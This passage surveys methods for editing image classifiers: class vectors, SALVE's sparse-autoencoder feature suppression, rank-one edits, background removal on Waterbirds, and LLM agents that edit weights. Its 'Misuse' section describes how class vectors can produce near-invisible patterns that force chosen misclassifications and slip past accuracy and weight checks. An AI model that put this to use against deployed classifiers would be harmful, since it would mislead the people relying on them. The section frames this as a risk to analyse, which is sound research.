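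After it was retrained on the labeled snowy photographs, ViT-B/16 had an average accuracy of 55.8%, with a standard deviation of 48.4 points across classes. A spread that large means the model classified almost every photograph correctly in some classes and almost none in others, apparently because retraining had made it favor certain labels.

Class vectors also use labels. Kim and Do trained the permanent snow edit on snowy pictures of a class and tested it on other snowy pictures of the same class. Santurkar and colleagues had a harder task, because their edit used a police van and had to help with seven other classes. Kim and Do did not report accuracy on snowplows or ordinary ImageNet pictures after the snow edit, so its side effects are unknown.

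The "iPod" test is weaker than its size implies because its 90 pictures are rotated, cropped and recolored versions of the same six objects. The model may have trained on one version of a teapot picture and been tested on another. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on the attacked pictures rose to 98.9%, although the unedited model labeled only 75.0% of the clean pictures correctly. Removing the influence of the text therefore can't explain the whole gain, and the edit must also have made the model more likely to label these objects correctly in general.

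### Misuse

Kim and Do show that an attacker could also use class vectors to design a small visual pattern, or a nearly invisible one, that makes a classifier mistake one chosen class for another. In tests on traffic signs, house numbers and aerial scenes, the patterns caused the intended mistake in at least 97% of cases on average.

The attack doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures stays the same. Neither a standard accuracy test nor a check for altered weights would reveal the attack. Kim and Do describe an attacker who has no access to the victim's model and works with a public model of the same design. They don't report a separate test of how well a pattern designed on one model transfers to another, so the success rate against an unseen model could be lower.

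Santurkar and colleagues had also warned about misuse. Rewriting works equally well for a harmful substitution, and the edited classifier could still pass an overall accuracy test if the concept were rare. Someone who downloads it can detect the change by comparing its weights with those of a trusted original, if one exists. Otherwise, they have to test it on the kind of pictures the edit targets, without knowing what kind that is.

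Kim and Do recommend analyzing possible threats and controlling access before anyone uses an edited model. They also plan to restrict their code and data to non-commercial use, which would discourage companies more than attackers.

### Features that nobody named in advance

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) first uses a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts that the classifier already represents, instead of starting from a mistake or a chosen concept. The autoencoder is a small network that converts each activation vector into a list of features and then reconstructs the vector from them. Training penalizes the total size of the features, so only a few are strongly active for any picture. A person then looks at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and works out what it represents.

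Flovik's main tests used a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The autoencoder reads the 512 activations that enter the final layer. Its decoder contains a number c_j for each activation j, which describes how much the chosen feature contributes to it. The edit scales the final layer's weights:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

This version suppresses a feature, and using a plus sign instead strengthens it. The user sets α. If α is 2 and c_j is 0.3, the edit multiplies every weight on activation j by 0.4. If c_j is 0.6, it sets those weights to zero. The same factor applies to the weights of all ten classes, so suppressing a feature reduces its influence on every class, including those that rely on the same activations for other reasons.

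Flovik found one dominant feature for most classes. Suppressing the feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely changed accuracy on the other nine classes. In a photograph with both a church and a golf ball, the edit changed the predicted label from "church" to "golf ball". Similar edits worked on ViT-B/16.

A feature that is active for one class and essential to it is hard to distinguish from the class itself. A feature that responds to towers, in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps, is more interesting. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the classifier can also recognize churches by their windows and steeples. Strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps but slightly lowered accuracy on chain saws, which suggests that the classifier treated towers as evidence against a chain saw. An engineer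 who only knew about churches and petrol pumps wouldn't have predicted this side effect.

### How much suppression a class can withstand

Flovik also estimates how strongly each picture depends on a feature. The critical threshold is the α at which the activations' total contribution to the correct class's score reaches zero. If z is this contribution before the edit and R is the same sum with each term multiplied by |c_j|, the estimate is:

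α_crit ≈ z / R

Suppose two activations contribute 6 and 2 to the score for "church", and their values of |c_j| are 0.5 and 0.1. Then z is 8, R is 3.2 and the estimate is 2.5. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 2 and can't become negative, so the actual threshold is 10, where the second contribution also reaches zero. The estimate is reasonable when few weights reach zero, which was usually true for ResNet-18 but not for the vision transformer. A label can change well before the threshold, as soon as another class has a higher score.

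How fully a class can be suppressed depends on how the classifier was trained. When Flovik fine-tuned it on batches of 8 to 16 pictures, he could suppress every class almost completely. With batches of 64 to 128, some classes were harder to suppress. Retraining the autoencoder ten times gave different sets of features but nearly identical suppression curves, so the difficulty seems to come mainly from the classifier.

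Editing one class without affecting others is harder when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one feature was active for babies, boys and girls alike. Moderately suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish still affected mostly that class, but stronger suppression disturbed the others more. Adding a vector based on the same feature to the activations gave nearly the same pattern. Flovik concludes that the quality of the features limits these edits more than the method used to apply them.

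### A rank-one edit without C

For comparison, Flovik removed the church class with a rank-one edit adapted from ROME. The key k comes from a single church picture, and the new value v∗ keeps that picture's scores but sets "church" to −10:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

This edit uses the rewriting formula with C replaced by the identity matrix, so it lacks the usual protection for other keys. Activations at this point in a ResNet-18 are never negative, so most pictures' keys overlap with the church key to some extent. The edit should therefore affect many unrelated pictures.

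Yet it did about as well as SALVE. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, and the other classes were largely unaffected. This is probably because of the task, in which the new value differs from the old one almost entirely in the score for "church". Suppose the edit lowers this score by 22 points for the church picture, and the key for a picture of a chain saw has a ratio of 0.5. The chain saw picture's score for "church" then falls by 11 points, but its score for "chain saw" barely changes, so its label stays the same.

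The protection C provides matters when a layer's output affects the scores of many classes, as in the inner layers that Santurkar and colleagues edited. There, moving the output for a chain saw halfway towards "road" could change the chain saw's scores for every class. The comparison shows that both methods can delete a class at the final layer, but it doesn't test SALVE against rewriting a concept.

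### Backgrounds and bird species

Some methods from 2026 come closer to editing a named concept. Several use Waterbirds, a dataset that combines land birds and waterbirds with land and water backgrounds. In most training pictures the background matches the bird, so waterbirds on land are especially hard to classify.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits weight matrices in CLIP's attention heads into rank-one parts and finds the concepts each part represents. Setting the strength of the background-related parts to zero worked better on Waterbirds than removing whole attention heads. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and replaces background features with their average values while CLIP processes an image. It reports the best accuracy on waterbirds on land among the methods it compared. Both approaches remove the background as evidence but don't replace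 it with another concept.

Removing a concept is simpler in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only those to choose a label. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates what the weights would have been if the model had been trained without a faulty or spurious concept. However, the classifier has to be built this way from the start, and its list has to include the concept.

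Language models can also make such edits. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, the agents don't see any pictures. To move a bird species to another class, an agent gets the classifier's responses to five pictures of the species and 64 reference pictures whose labels should stay the same. In a preliminary test, over 90% of the changes that Claude Opus made were to the final layer. They were mostly rank-one updates that raised the score of the new class and lowered that of the old one by the same amount:

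W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

Here e_t and e_y select the rows for the new and old classes, and β sets the strength. In one common version, d selects the eight features that are most active for the species compared with the reference pictures, so the edit changes only 16 weights. The comparison avoids features that all the pictures share, which gives other pictures some protection, but unlike C it ignores how features vary together.

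The same work trains classifiers to be easier to edit by simulating such updates during training. For ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, a score reflecting both the success and the side effects of edits rose from 0.50 to 0.74 with GPT-6 Astra as the editor, and from 0.33 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 5.5. In four of the nine settings, ordinary classifiers were already easy to edit and this training added little on average. Most of the results come from one trained network per setting, but they support Flovik's finding that training affects how well later edits work.

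### Concept, class or image

If a classifier labels a school bus on a snowy road "snowplow", the method of Yang and colleagues would start from that image and its correct label. The edit would probably also help with similar photographs, but nobody would have specified that snow was the problem. X-Edit also corrects images.

Class vectors change how a classifier treats one class, so an engineer could use them to move snowy school buses closer to ordinary ones, but would need another edit, with other pictures, for fire trucks. The vector for snow on a bus represents a concept, but the published test applies it one class at a time.

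SALVE changes a feature's influence on every class. If the autoencoder found a feature for snow, suppressing it would in effect edit a concept, and the classifier would have less evidence for labeling the bus a "snowplow". If the feature responded mainly to snowplows, suppressing it would delete that class. Of these methods, only rewriting starts with two named concepts and makes the layer process one as the other.
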